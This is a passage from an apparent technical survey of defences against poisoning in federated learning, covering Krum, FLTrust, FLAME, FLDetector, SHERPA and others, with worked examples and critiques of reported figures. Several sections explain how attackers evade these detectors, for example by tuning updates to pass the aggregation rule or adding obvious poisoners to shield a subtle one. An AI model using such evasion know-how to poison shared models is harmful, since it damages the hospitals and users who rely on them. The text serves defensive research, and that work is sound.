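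The stated reason for rejecting client 5 is true, since it scored 3.43 and no other client scored above 0.03. But client 5 could be an attacker pushing the second parameter up, or the only hospital in the group that treats children. Both would send (0, 1) and get the same score. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data are distributed among the machines as a possible cause of Byzantine failure, so to them a client with rare data can be one of the faults that Krum is designed to tolerate. Treating rare data as a fault makes sense in a data centre, where an engineer can reshuffle the data among machines, but a children's hospital can't swap patients with other hospitals.

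A second children's hospital with the same data wouldn't improve client 5's score. With six clients the rule counts three neighbours, and client 5's squared distances to them would be 0, 1.62 and 1.81, which again add up to 3.43. The server also has to reject some updates even when there are no attackers, so if it keeps 80 of 100, it rejects 20 honest ones in every round.

### What a counterfactual reason adds

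The server could instead tell client 5 what would have changed the decision: "Multi-Krum would have accepted your update if its score had been below 0.03." This also shows how far the update was from being accepted. Client 5's score was more than a hundred times the limit, while a client that scored 0.031 might be accepted next round. Anyone with the five updates can check the statement by changing client 5's update and running the rule again.

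However, the 0.03 depends on what the other clients sent, so it is not a fixed standard. If client 5 had sent (0.9, 0.15), it would have scored 0.015, and the server would have dropped client 2 instead. Client 2's update would be unchanged, but the server would reject it because client 5 had moved closer to the group.

The counterfactual also doesn't show how client 5 could have produced a different update. An honest hospital would have to find different patients or stop training on the ones it has. An attacker can send (0.9, 0.15), which raises the average for the second parameter from 0.05 to 0.0875, and do the same next round. Khan and colleagues describe an attack called Dyn-Opt that automates this by searching for the largest harmful change that still gets past the aggregation rule. The explanation is therefore more useful to the attacker than to the hospital. To tell an attacker from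 an honest hospital, the server needs evidence about what the client's model has learned. SHERPA gets this evidence by examining which parts of an input the model relies on.

### FLTrust

Krum has only the clients' updates to go on, and any of them could be malicious. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a reference update of its own, like the one behind trajectory Shapley values. The server computes this update, $\Delta_0$, in each round from a small clean dataset called the root dataset. Each client's trust score depends on the angle between its update and the reference:

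$$T_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big)$$

The server rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i$$

Because of the rescaling, an attacker gains nothing by multiplying its update by a large constant. The rescaling also enlarges short updates, which Cao and colleagues expect to come mostly from honest clients.

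The server rejects an update completely when it points at least 90 degrees away from the reference. This is easier to explain than Krum's ranking, because a client's trust score depends on the root dataset but not on what the other clients sent. With a reference of (1, 0), clients 1 to 4 in the example get trust scores of at least 0.99 and client 5 gets zero. If including some children in the root dataset changed the reference to (1, 0.5), client 5 would score 0.45 and get 11% of the total weight. An honest client with rare data should therefore ask what was in the root dataset.

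A root dataset can take little effort to collect. Cao and colleagues needed fewer than 100 examples, and they report that Google had employees type on its keyboard to create such a dataset. They require the dataset to be free of poisoned examples and not to differ too much from the clients' combined data. Their proof makes the stricter assumption that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution. The guarantee then holds for any number of malicious clients, because the reference doesn't depend on a majority of clients.

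In experiments on MNIST with the digits spread evenly across clients, FLTrust had an error rate of 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious and had tailored their updates to its rule. FedAvg had the same error rate without any attack. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%. Krum's 10% error rate without an attack, compared with FedAvg's 4%, suggests that Krum loses accuracy by discarding nearly all the honest updates.

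A backdoor update can still be accepted if it points in roughly the same direction as the reference. With a reference of (1, 0), an attacker that sends (1, 0.3) gets a trust score of 0.96, and the server accepts the 0.3 along with the rest of the update.

### FLAME

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME (2022) to defend against backdoors. Because its filter may miss some poisoned updates, they added two further steps to limit the damage those updates can do.

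1. The server computes the cosine distance, $1 - \cos(w^i, w^j)$, between every pair of local models. A clustering algorithm looks for a dense group containing more than half of the clients, and the server rejects everyone outside it.
2. The server finds the median length $S$ of all the updates and shrinks any longer one to that length: $\Delta_i \cdot \min(1, S/\lVert \Delta_i \rVert)$.
3. It averages the remaining updates, adds the result to the global model, and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to each parameter. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much noise it uses.

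The noise is meant to disable any backdoor that gets past the filter. Step 2 keeps the remaining updates small, so that a little noise is enough and accuracy on ordinary inputs drops less.

If both parameters in the example start the round at zero, the local models equal the updates. Clients 1 to 4 are within 0.01 of each other in cosine distance, and client 5 is at least 0.89 from each of them, so FLAME rejects client 5 as outside the majority group. The server also shortens client 2's update from length 1.1 to 1, and should tell client 2 that it kept 91% of the update. No client is responsible for the noise, and the server has to record the noise it drew for the round to be reproducible later.

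FLAME assumes that honest clients are in the majority and that their models form one dense group. In a federation of 60 general hospitals and 40 specialised ones, the second assumption can fail even without an attacker, and the 40 specialised hospitals would then get the same explanation as a backdoor client.

### FLDetector

FLDetector compares a client with its own past. Khan and colleagues describe the procedure. In round $t$, the server predicts the client's update from the previous one:

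$$\hat{\Delta}_k^t = \Delta_k^{t-1} + \hat{H}^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The server uses the last few rounds to calculate $\hat{H}^t$, which estimates how an update changes when the global model moves. A client's suspicion score is the distance between its actual and predicted updates, averaged over those rounds. If the scores split into clusters, the server labels the cluster with the higher average score as malicious. It then stops training, removes those clients and starts again, so a false positive excludes an honest client from the federation, not just from one round.

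This rule is more tolerant of unusual clients. In the first section, the trauma centre sent −0.04 while the parameter was at 0.50, and the global model then moved to 0.56. Suppose $\hat{H}$ is −0.5, so that raising the parameter by 0.06 should lower each hospital's next update by 0.03. The server then predicts −0.07 for the trauma centre and +0.17 for the cancer centre. If they send those values, both have a suspicion score of zero, even though their updates differ. Having different patients would not be enough for FLDetector to reject the trauma centre, whose updates would also have to be hard to predict.

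The assumption is that an attacker makes up its updates instead of calculating them from data. But the hospital in the first section calculates its updates from tumour scans it has relabelled. The relabelled dataset has a loss function like any other, and the hospital's updates lower that loss. Because the hospital uses the same false labels every round, its updates change in the ordinary way as the global model moves, and the server can predict them as well as it predicts any other client's. For this reason Jia and colleagues say that FLDetector "fundamentally cannot detect data poisoning attacks".

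FLDetector also needs each client's recent history. Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with federations of phones, where clients take part only occasionally.

### FLDetector's error rates

Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector with 20% of the clients malicious and every client taking part in every round. They used the scaling attack described in the first section and two others. In the edge attack, malicious clients add mislabelled examples from a very different distribution. In the attack called A Little Is Enough (ALIE), they train on triggers, as in the scaling attack, but then compute the updates they send by solving an optimization problem. These are the results for two of the datasets, with 100 clients each:

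| Dataset | Attack | Clients classified correctly | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaling | 96% | 3.8% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling | 40% | 53.8% | 85% |
| MNIST | Edge | 16% | 80% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Edge | 16% | 80% | 100% |
| MNIST | ALIE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALIE | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A detector that never flagged anyone would classify 80% of these clients correctly. FLDetector was more accurate than that in only two of the 15 combinations of five datasets and three attacks. On CIFAR-10 under the scaling attack, it flagged 43 honest clients and 3 malicious ones. Removing all 46 would leave 37 honest clients and 17 attackers, raising the attackers' share from 20% to 31%.

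The zeros mean that FLDetector got every client wrong, so it must have separated the two groups perfectly and then labelled the wrong one as malicious. The ALIE clients were probably easier to predict than the honest ones, because an optimized update contains less of the randomness of ordinary training. The suspicion score was informative, but the explanation attached to it ("this client is inconsistent, so it is malicious") was backwards. Reversing the labels wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reduce the 96% to 4%.

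That 96% is evidence against the claim that FLDetector can't detect data poisoning. Jia and colleagues used a scaling factor of 1, so the attackers sent the updates that their poisoned data produced, and FLDetector caught 19 of 20 attackers on MNIST. Poisoned data may sometimes make updates harder to predict, for example because FLDetector uses the same $\hat{H}$ for every client, and it fits some datasets badly. But then it could also fit an honest client with rare data badly. A fairer claim is that FLDetector has no reliable way to detect data poisoning. The edge attack, which also follows the protocol, supports this.

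The researchers who reported these results were proposing FLForensics, a method for tracing an attack after the model is deployed, so they had an interest in showing that earlier detectors fail. Khan and colleagues had no rival detector to promote but reached a similar conclusion. When they added small perturbations to the features or labels, FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST or on images of clothing, but it missed every attacker on FEMNIST, where each client holds one real person's handwriting. They attribute this to honest updates lying further apart on FEMNIST.

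They also designed an attack for clients that know how FLDetector works. A malicious client calculates the server's prediction, adds a harmful change as large as the average honest client's prediction error, and sends the result, so its suspicion score looks ordinary. At least some attackers escaped detection in 30 of the 32 settings they tried.

### How researchers test these rules

*Decoding FL Defenses*, by Khan and colleagues, classifies defences by how they process updates, what the server knows, and when the defence acts. Krum and FLDetector both discard updates and need no data on the server, but FLDetector also needs past rounds. FLTrust changes the weights given to updates and needs a small dataset on the server. Khan and colleagues then examined how 50 defence papers tested their methods and found six recurring problems.

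| Problem | How common it was | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | about 30% relied on MNIST | models trained on it withstand attacks without much help |
| IID clients | about half | honest updates lie close together, so attackers stand out |
| Slow training algorithms | about 40% | attackers get more rounds in which to do damage |
| Few large federations | only 24% tested one | attackers are rarer, and many clients lack a history |
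| Naive attacks | about 40% | a rule can look robust because nobody tried to evade it |
| Accuracy only for the global model | only 4% measured it per client | harm to particular clients stays hidden |

To measure the effect of the dataset, they used the trimmed mean, a rule that drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With 20% of the clients malicious, the attack reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on other datasets. The training algorithm also mattered. An earlier study had trained on MNIST for 2,000 rounds with a slow algorithm, and an attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. FedAvg reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered its accuracy only to 96%.

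Even experiments with non-IID data can be too easy for a defense. A common way to split a dataset, also used by Jia and colleagues, sorts the clients into as many groups as there are classes and gives each group extra examples of one class. Khan and colleagues show that clients in the same group then have very similar data. A Dirichlet split instead varies both the number of examples and the mix of classes from client to client, as real federations do. On the clothing images, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy under attack with the most uneven grouped split, but 59% with the most uneven Dirichlet split. A stronger attack reduced accuracy on that Dirichlet split to 51%.

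Experiments that use a grouped split probably underestimate how often these rules would reject an honest client with rare data. With 100 clients and ten classes, a client that specialises in one class has about nine others like it, whereas the only trauma centre in a federation has no similar clients.

Overall accuracy can also hide the harm. When Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class but one, overall accuracy without an attack was 68%, but accuracy averaged over the ten classes was 52%. Overall accuracy could similarly hide the loss of the only hospital with many fracture scans. An administrator therefore needs accuracy per class, and preferably per hospital, to notice that the rule is rejecting the wrong client.

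Very large federations may not need to reject updates. In a test with about 300,000 clients and text from Stack Overflow, an attack did serious damage when 20% of the clients were malicious, which would have meant compromising 60,000 devices. The same attack had no effect when fewer than 2% were malicious, even with plain averaging. This result covers only one dataset and one untargeted attack, so it provides little evidence about backdoors.

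### GShield

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) is designed to learn what honest updates look like in a given federation before rejecting any. Training starts with "safe rounds", in which the method assumes there are no attackers. The server clusters the updates by cosine similarity, treats the largest dense cluster as honest, and records the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of its similarity scores. It uses these figures from several rounds to build a Gaussian model of honest scores. In later rounds, it averages only the updates whose scores fit the model.

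An update is then rejected because its score is too far from normal. If the scores in the safe rounds averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03, an update that scored 0.60 would be ten standard deviations below the mean. This is a better reason than Krum's in one respect, because the limit is based on how much honest clients usually vary in that federation and doesn't change with the other updates in the round.

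Sameera and colleagues say that GShield needs no clean dataset on the server and no prior knowledge of attackers. But it relies on the safe rounds as FLTrust relies on its root dataset, and an attacker who is present from the start can help define what counts as normal. They report that accuracy on the attacked class improved by 43% to 65% after GShield excluded malicious and low-quality clients. They defend against label flipping, which Khan and colleagues consider a naive attack.

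GShield's treatment of rare data is harder to defend. Its stated aim is to remove "malicious and low-quality" updates, and a client with unusual patients can fall into the same category as an attacker. If the safe rounds really contain no attackers, every update that the clustering leaves out of the honest group comes from an honest client. The trauma centre would be missing from the definition of normal behaviour before the server started looking for attackers. If the safe rounds can be trusted, the server could instead record a separate normal range for each hospital, although the same hospitals would have to keep taking part.

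## SHERPA: explaining a rejection by what the client's model looks at

The rules in the previous section compare updates as lists of numbers, but a client's parameters can be a poor guide to its predictions. Two networks can have very different parameters and make identical predictions, for instance if they contain the same hidden units in a different order. An attacker can also copy an honest model and change only its last layer, so that the predictions are wrong even though nearly all the parameters match the honest model's. *SHERPA*, presented by Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, raises both problems. Its server compares clients by which parts of an input their models rely on.

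In each round, the server does the following:

1. It runs SHAP on every client's local model, using the same few reference inputs for all of them. This produces one map per class and reference input, showing which parts of the input raise or lower the model's output for that class.
2. It sorts all the clients' maps into clusters with an algorithm called HDBSCAN.
3. It looks for clusters that contain maps for different classes.
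4. It gives each client a suspicion point for every map it has in such a cluster.
5. It excludes the clients with the most points and reduces the weight of the others in proportion to their points.

### SHAP

SHAP calculates Shapley values for the parts of an input, called features, which in an image are the pixels. The utility of a group of features is the model's output for one class when neutral background values replace all the other features. A feature's Shapley value is called its attribution.

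Suppose a model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.1 on a blank scan, 0.7 when only a dark patch is visible, 0.2 when only the bright rim around it is visible, and 0.9 when both are. Revealing the patch adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.65. Revealing the rim adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its attribution is 0.15. The two attributions add up to 0.80, the difference between the probabilities for the full scan and the blank one.

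An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and therefore about $10^{236}$ groups of pixels, so SHAP software approximates the sum over those groups. Sandeepa and colleagues tried two approximations, the gradient explainer and the deep explainer, and found similar detection rates with both.

A digit model has ten outputs, so one reference image produces ten maps of 28 × 28 numbers per client. If the image shows a 3, the map for "7" mostly shows why the model does not classify it as a 7. The server can take reference images from the data it used to train the first global model. Sandeepa and colleagues say that generated data, random values or zeros would also work. Most of their MNIST results needed only one image, which is much less data than the root dataset in FLTrust.

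### HDBSCAN

With 20 clients, ten classes and one reference image, the server has 200 maps. It treats each map as a point in 784-dimensional space. Honest clients' maps for the same class, such as "7", should lie close together.

HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points without needing to know in advance how many there are. It first calculates each point's core distance, which is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then it replaces the ordinary distance between two points by

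$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{d_{\text{core}}(a),\ d_{\text{core}}(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

A point without close neighbours has a large core distance, so the algorithm treats it as far from every other point, even those in a dense group beside it. It links the points into a tree by their shortest distances, cuts the longest links first, and keeps the groups that persist as it cuts. It labels the remaining points as outliers. FLAME uses the same algorithm, but on the clients' parameters.

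### Suspicion points

Each map carries the label of the output it explains. The server adds a point for every map in a cluster if their labels differ, and no points if they are all the same. SHERPA treats the outliers as one more cluster, so the same rule applies to them.

The threshold for exclusion is the average number of points per client. A client $k$ below the threshold, with $S_k$ points, has its usual weight multiplied by

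$$1 - \frac{S_k}{|C|\,|d_s|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes and $|d_s|$ the number of reference inputs. Their product is the number of maps each client has, so a client with points for two of its ten maps keeps 80% of its weight.

This works well against clients that train on random labels. A model trained this way doesn't learn which strokes belong to which digit, so its ten maps look much alike. In an illustration with three such clients among ten, all the attackers' maps fell into one cluster. That would give each attacker ten points, while the honest clients, whose clusters each contain one class, would get none. The outcome does not depend on most clients being honest, because a few honest clients can also form consistent clusters.

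### What an administrator sees when a client swaps 1 and 7

Sandeepa and colleagues also show the clusters for a targeted attack, in which three of ten clients swap the labels 1 and 7 in their training data. The maps for the other eight digits form ordinary clusters. The remaining two clusters are mixed:

| Clients | Map for output "1" | Map for output "7" | Other eight maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven honest clients | cluster A | cluster B | with the other clients |
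| Three malicious clients | cluster B | cluster A | with the other clients |

An administrator could check this by looking at the maps. Suppose the reference image is a 7. In an honest model, the horizontal bar at the top should raise the output for "7" and lower it for "1", since a 1 has no such bar. In a malicious client's model, the bar should raise the output for "1" and lower it for "7". The server could put the two pairs of maps side by side and report: "In client 4's model, the strokes of a 7 raise the output for 1, and the strokes of a 1 raise the output for 7. The other eight classes look normal."

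This is much more informative than a Krum score, which would show only that client 4's update lay far from its neighbours. It identifies the two classes, shows the administrator which training examples to ask about, and suggests that somebody swapped two labels.

Sandeepa and colleagues say their method can investigate an attacker's "malicious intentions", but a hospital whose export software mixed up two diagnosis codes would produce the same maps. The explanation would also help that hospital, which could find and correct the mistake. It would be less useful to an honest hospital with unusual patients.

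### Experiments

The main experiments ran for 20 rounds with 20 clients, 10 of which trained on random labels. Two of the datasets contain images (MNIST and Fashion, which shows clothing), and two contain records of network traffic (NSL-KDD and 5G-NIDD), which the model classifies as normal or as an attack.

| Dataset | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy, no attackers | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy with SHERPA |
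|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 10% | 87.5% | 76.9% | 87.3% |
| Fashion | 6% | 8% | 71.4% | 66.6% | 70.8% |
| NSL-KDD | 24.4% | 2% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 5G-NIDD | 16.4% | 14% | 99.4% | 92.6% | 98.9% |

SHERPA restored nearly all the lost accuracy on every dataset. But on NSL-KDD, it excluded about a quarter of the honest clients to gain 1.5 points of accuracy. Excluding them probably lowered accuracy so little because other clients had similar data. Sandeepa and colleagues do not say how they divided the data among clients, so we can't tell from the results what happens to an honest client with rare data. With 100 clients instead of 20, the server missed 12% of the attackers on NSL-KDD, up from 2%, and still flagged 24.4% of the honest clients.

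The paper compares SHERPA on MNIST with Multi-Krum, MOAT (an earlier SHAP-based method) and FoolsGold, which weights clients by how similar their past updates are. The table gives the share of the 20 clients that each method classified correctly. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the share for whichever trivial method does better, flagging nobody or flagging everybody.

| Malicious clients | SHERPA | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | MOAT | Trivial method |
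|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 96% | 90% | 67% | 90% |
| 30% | 100% | 72% | 74% | 62% | 70% |
| 50% | 100% | 55% | 62% | 43% | 50% |
| 80% | 98% | 60% | 78% | 66% | 80% |

The 98% is the most impressive number in the paper, but Sandeepa and colleagues wrongly describe it as the share of attackers found. SHERPA found all the attackers and also flagged 10% of the honest clients, of which there were only four. The three other methods did worse than flagging every client would have. This is unsurprising because they depend on comparing each client with the rest, and most of the rest were malicious.

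The number of reference inputs matters most when there are few classes. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the clients trained models to classify faces as male or female. SHERPA classified 56% of clients correctly with one reference photograph and 94% with five. A model with two classes produces only two maps per photograph, and if its outputs are probabilities, one map is the other with the signs reversed, so one photograph provides little to cluster. However, the server used ten reference inputs for the network traffic datasets, which also have two classes, and still flagged many honest clients.

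On MNIST, a second reference image reduced the false positive rate from 15.4% to 1.4%, and five images reduced it to 0.4%. Computation time rose roughly in proportion to the number of images, from 0.5 seconds for one to 5.1 seconds for ten. In a separate timing test, a round with 20 clients took 16 seconds on MNIST, or 0.8 seconds per client, and 1.3 seconds on NSL-KDD, whose inputs have fewer features. This is easily fast enough for a federation of hospitals, but processing updates from 10,000 phones at 0.8 seconds each would take more than two hours on the same machine.

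Sandeepa and colleagues also looked at a privacy attack, in which 3 of 10 clients labelled everyone with black hair as male. Honest clients correct this error when they train on photographs of people with black hair, so the attackers can tell from the global model when such photographs are in use. Their guesses were right 85.2% of the time during the poisoning and 31.6% after it stopped. The other reported figures fit a classifier that always gives the same answer, so the attack did fail, even though 31.6% looks worse than chance. This shows the benefit of removing the attackers, whichever method finds them.

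### Figures that do not agree

The paper contains five sets of error rates for SHERPA on MNIST with half of the clients malicious and, apparently, one reference image.

| Experiment | False positive rate | False negative rate | Clients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets | 0% | 10% | 95.0% |
| Comparison with other methods | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gradient explainer | 4% | 15% | 90.5% |
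| Deep explainer | 1% | 15% | 92.0% |
| Number of reference inputs | 15.4% | 0% | 92.3% |

Both experiments at the top of the table used 20 clients, and the two tests of explainers used 10. The random reference image could explain some of the spread, since a different image gives different maps. Sandeepa and colleagues don't discuss the differences, which matter to an administrator because a method that flags no honest clients is far easier to use than one that flags 15% of them.

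The CelebA results have a different problem. Sandeepa and colleagues say that half of the ten clients were malicious, but the figures fit only if three were. With one photograph, SHERPA correctly identified 60% of the malicious clients and 54.3% of the honest ones. Overall accuracy would then be 57% if half the clients were malicious, but the reported 56% if three in ten were. The rates with five photographs also fit three in ten. If that is the right number, flagging nobody would have classified 70% of the clients correctly, so SHERPA with one photograph was less accurate than having no detector.

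### The algorithm as printed

The description in words and the pseudocode differ on who gets excluded. In words, the server eliminates clients that "exceed" the average number of points. In the pseudocode, it eliminates those with at least the average. These are the results of applying both versions to ten clients with ten maps each:

| Round | Points | Average | Excluded if "at least" | Excluded if "exceed" |
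|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers, each cluster has one class | 0 for everyone | 0 | all ten | nobody |
| Five clients train on random labels | 10 per attacker, 0 for the others | 5 | the five attackers | the five attackers |
| Three clients swap 1 and 7 | 2 for everyone | 2 | all ten | nobody |
| No attackers, one client has two outlying maps for different classes | 2 for that client, 0 for the others | 0.2 | that client | that client |

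The pseudocode always excludes at least one client, because at least one score must equal or exceed the average. When all the scores tie, the server excludes every client, and the printed sum then sets every parameter of the global model to zero. Ideally, a round without attackers would produce such a tie, with every score at zero. The version in words handles ties sensibly, but it still excludes at least one client whenever the scores differ, even if every client is honest. The experiments could not reveal this problem, because Sandeepa and colleagues report error rates only for federations with at least 10% malicious clients.

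The label swap exposes a more serious problem in both versions. When a cluster contains conflicting labels, the pseudocode marks the whole cluster as malicious and gives each client a point for every map it has there. SHERPA's maps reveal the attack clearly, but clusters A and B each contain maps from all ten clients, so the seven honest clients get two points each, the same as the three attackers. The server then excludes everyone or no one. If it excludes no one, it multiplies every client's weight by 0.8, which leaves the attackers' influence relative to the honest clients unchanged.

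Released code might show that the real program works differently, but the public record of *SHERPA* contains only the PDF, and the laboratory's page about it has no link to code. All the detection results with a specified attack are for random labels, where the scoring rule works.

*FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested SHERPA against label swaps on ten clients with non-IID data, using two image datasets and one of news articles. Between 20% and 80% of the clients swapped two labels. SHERPA was the worst of the five existing defences at keeping the attack success rate down, though Xiong and colleagues were proposing a rival method. They suggest that SHAP's approximations may have missed important features. Tied scores would also explain the result, but it is unclear how they implemented the scoring. In their timings, a full CIFAR-10 training run took 58 minutes with SHERPA and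 46 with Krum, but SHERPA was faster than Krum on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so the extra time was small compared with the variation between runs.

The obvious fix is to give each cluster the label that most of its maps carry, and to add points only for the maps that disagree. In the swap example, the three attackers would then get two points each and the honest clients none. The average would be 0.6, and the server would exclude the right three clients. But this fix needs an honest majority, because if six of the ten clients swapped the labels, the server would exclude the four honest ones. The server could instead run SHAP on a model it had trained itself and label each cluster according to where that model's maps fell. It would then need good data, as it does in FLTrust, but not an honest majority.

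Neither repair fixes the threshold. Suppose 5 of 20 clients train on random labels and get ten points each, a sixth swaps two labels and gets two points, and the rest get none. The sixth client scores below the average of 2.6, so the server keeps it at 80% of its weight. An attacker could therefore add obvious poisoners to protect a subtle one. A fixed limit on the share of a client's maps that conflict would prevent this and allow a round to end without any exclusions.

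### Rare data and backdoors

The pseudocode checks that each cluster contains only one class. It doesn't check that each class forms only one cluster, although Sandeepa and colleagues write that honest clients' maps for the same class should fall in the same cluster. This omission helps some honest clients. In the previous section, FLAME rejected 40 specialised hospitals because 60 general hospitals formed the majority. If the specialised hospitals' maps for "fracture" formed a second cluster containing only that class, SHERPA would give them no points.

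A single trauma centre has no such protection. If its maps for "fracture" and "tumour" are both unlike any other client's, they become outliers with different labels and the centre receives two points, which may be enough to exclude it. The administrator could at least see from the explanation which two classes are unusual and what the model relies on for each.

The same omission helps attackers that work together. Suppose several clients relabel tumours as "neither" and their maps for "neither" form a separate cluster. All the labels in it agree, so it attracts no suspicion, even though these clients use "neither" differently from everyone else.

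Backdoors can escape detection more simply. If the hospital trains its model to answer "neither" for any scan with a white square, the model's maps for scans without the square may be entirely normal. A reference scan would reveal the backdoor only if it contained the square, so the server would again need to know the trigger. Using random values or zeros as reference inputs would not help. Sandeepa and colleagues did not test SHERPA on a backdoor with such a trigger.

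### MOAT

In MOAT (Manna, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2021), the server also computes SHAP attributions for each client's model, but it then calculates z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a client's value lies from the average of all clients. It flags a client whose z-scores pass a threshold $\varepsilon$.

If seven honest clients give a pixel an attribution of 0.6 and three malicious ones give it 0.1, the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.23. The attackers then have a z-score of −1.5 and the honest clients +0.7, so a threshold of 1 flags all three attackers and a threshold of 2 flags none. If five of the ten clients are malicious, every client is exactly one standard deviation from the average. If eight are malicious, the attackers' z-score is −0.5 and the honest clients' is +2, so a threshold of 1 flags only the honest clients.

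Sandeepa and colleagues criticise MOAT because a good value for the threshold $\varepsilon$ is hard to know in advance and varies between datasets. In their comparison, MOAT missed 56% of the attackers and flagged 58% of the honest clients when half were malicious. An unsuitable threshold could produce results this poor, so they are better evidence of how hard MOAT is to set up than of how well SHAP attributions work. SHERPA replaces the threshold with clusters and an average, which an administrator doesn't have to set. But the average has its own problem, and HDBSCAN still has settings to choose, such as the minimum size of a cluster.

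### LayerCAM-AE

*Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents LayerCAM-AE, a method that uses heat maps instead of SHAP. The inner layers of an image network produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that indicate where in the image certain patterns occur. Grad-CAM combines these grids into a heat map, giving more weight to those that affect the output more. LayerCAM refines this by weighting each location in a grid separately, which produces finer heat maps.

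The server makes heat maps for each client's model and passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds patterns well only if they are similar to its training data. If the average difference between a client's heat maps and the rebuilt versions is above a threshold, the server marks the client as suspicious for that round. It classifies the client as malicious only if this happens often enough within a set number of rounds.

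This voting protects an honest client that looks suspicious in one round, but it also lets an attacker poison some rounds without being rejected. If the server required three suspicious rounds out of five, an attacker could poison two in every five indefinitely.

Zheng and colleagues report that LayerCAM-AE found every malicious client and flagged no honest ones on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-100, with both IID and non-IID data. The clients trained ResNet-50 and REGNETY-800MF networks, which the abstract wrongly describes as defences that LayerCAM-AE surpassed. In *GradCAM-AE*, Zheng and Li describe a similar method for other networks and datasets.

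The attackers in this work alter their models to reduce overall accuracy while keeping them close enough to the global model to pass a distance check. The perfect scores are good evidence that heat maps can reveal damage that a distance check misses, but they don't show whether heat maps can detect label swaps or backdoors, which leave most of a model's behaviour intact.

LayerCAM-AE also explains less than SHERPA. The heat map shows which regions a model relies on, but the server rejects the model because the autoencoder rebuilt its heat maps badly in too many rounds. An administrator can't tell from the heat map which part was rebuilt badly. The server could show this by subtracting the rebuilt version from the original and highlighting the difference.

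### Whether anyone tested the explanations

SHERPA as printed fails the first section's test of a true explanation, because changing the stated reason need not change the decision. Suppose the server excludes client 4 and explains that the client's maps for 1 and 7 are swapped. If we replace those two maps with honest ones and rerun the algorithm, the two other attackers still make both clusters mixed, so client 4 still gets two points, ties with everyone else, and is excluded. The explanation describes client 4's model correctly, but it isn't why the server excluded the client. With the majority-label repair, the swapped maps would be the reason, because replacing them would lower client 4's score to zero.

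Sandeepa and colleagues did not run such a test. They measured how often SHERPA classified clients correctly, and they treat showing an administrator the suspicious maps as the explanation. They also did not check whether the maps describe the models accurately. The server could check this by blanking out the pixels with the highest attributions and seeing whether the output falls more than it does when random pixels are blanked out. The tests Zheng and colleagues list for LayerCAM-AE likewise cover detection, accuracy, scale and running time.

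As evidence that SHAP is useful to people, Sandeepa and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues, in which SHAP helped users make fairly accurate decisions in less time than other explanation methods. No one in that study had to judge a federated client. The pictures also may not always be distinctive. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) found visual explanations of honest and malicious models "nearly visually indistinguishable", and *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) shows that poisoned clients can shift a global model's explanations while leaving its labels mostly intact.

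A direct test would take little effort. Researchers could swap a random pair of labels on some clients, give other clients unusual but correctly labelled data, and show administrators the maps without saying which clients are which. They could then count how often administrators name the swapped pair of classes, and how often they accuse a client with unusual data.

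## FedDebug and TraceFL: finding the client behind one prediction

The methods so far assess an update while the server is combining it with others. An administrator may start from one bad prediction, such as a tumour that the global model labelled "neither", and want to know which hospital's update caused it. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that if developers cannot trace such errors, it may be impossible to hold a hospital responsible for supplying bad data or to deter others from doing so. In some cases, the developers might have to withdraw the model from every site.

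### How FedDebug searches for a faulty client

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) borrows differential testing from software testing. The tester gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike and suspects the one that behaves differently. In the paper's example, several hospitals report a high training loss, and the developer running the server suspects that one hospital has mislabelled its X-rays. The developer has no test images, so FedDebug generates its own.

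1. The server generates a pool of 1,000 images of random noise in the format the model expects.
2. It keeps an image if at least five clients' models give it the same label and it has not already kept an image on which exactly those clients agreed. By default it stops at ten images.
3. For each image, it records which neurons in each client's model are active, meaning that their output is above 0.003.
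4. It leaves out each client in turn and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models.
5. It treats the group with the highest count as normal and names the client it left out as faulty.

Suppose four clients' models respond to an image as follows:

| Client | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| D | 1, 6, 7 |

If the server leaves out D, the other three models share neurons 1, 2 and 3. If it leaves out any other client instead, the remaining models share only neuron 1, so the server names D.

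This rule finds clients whose models leave common neurons inactive, but it can miss clients whose models activate too many. If D's model activated all seven neurons, leaving out D would still give a count of three, while leaving out B would give four, so the server would name B.

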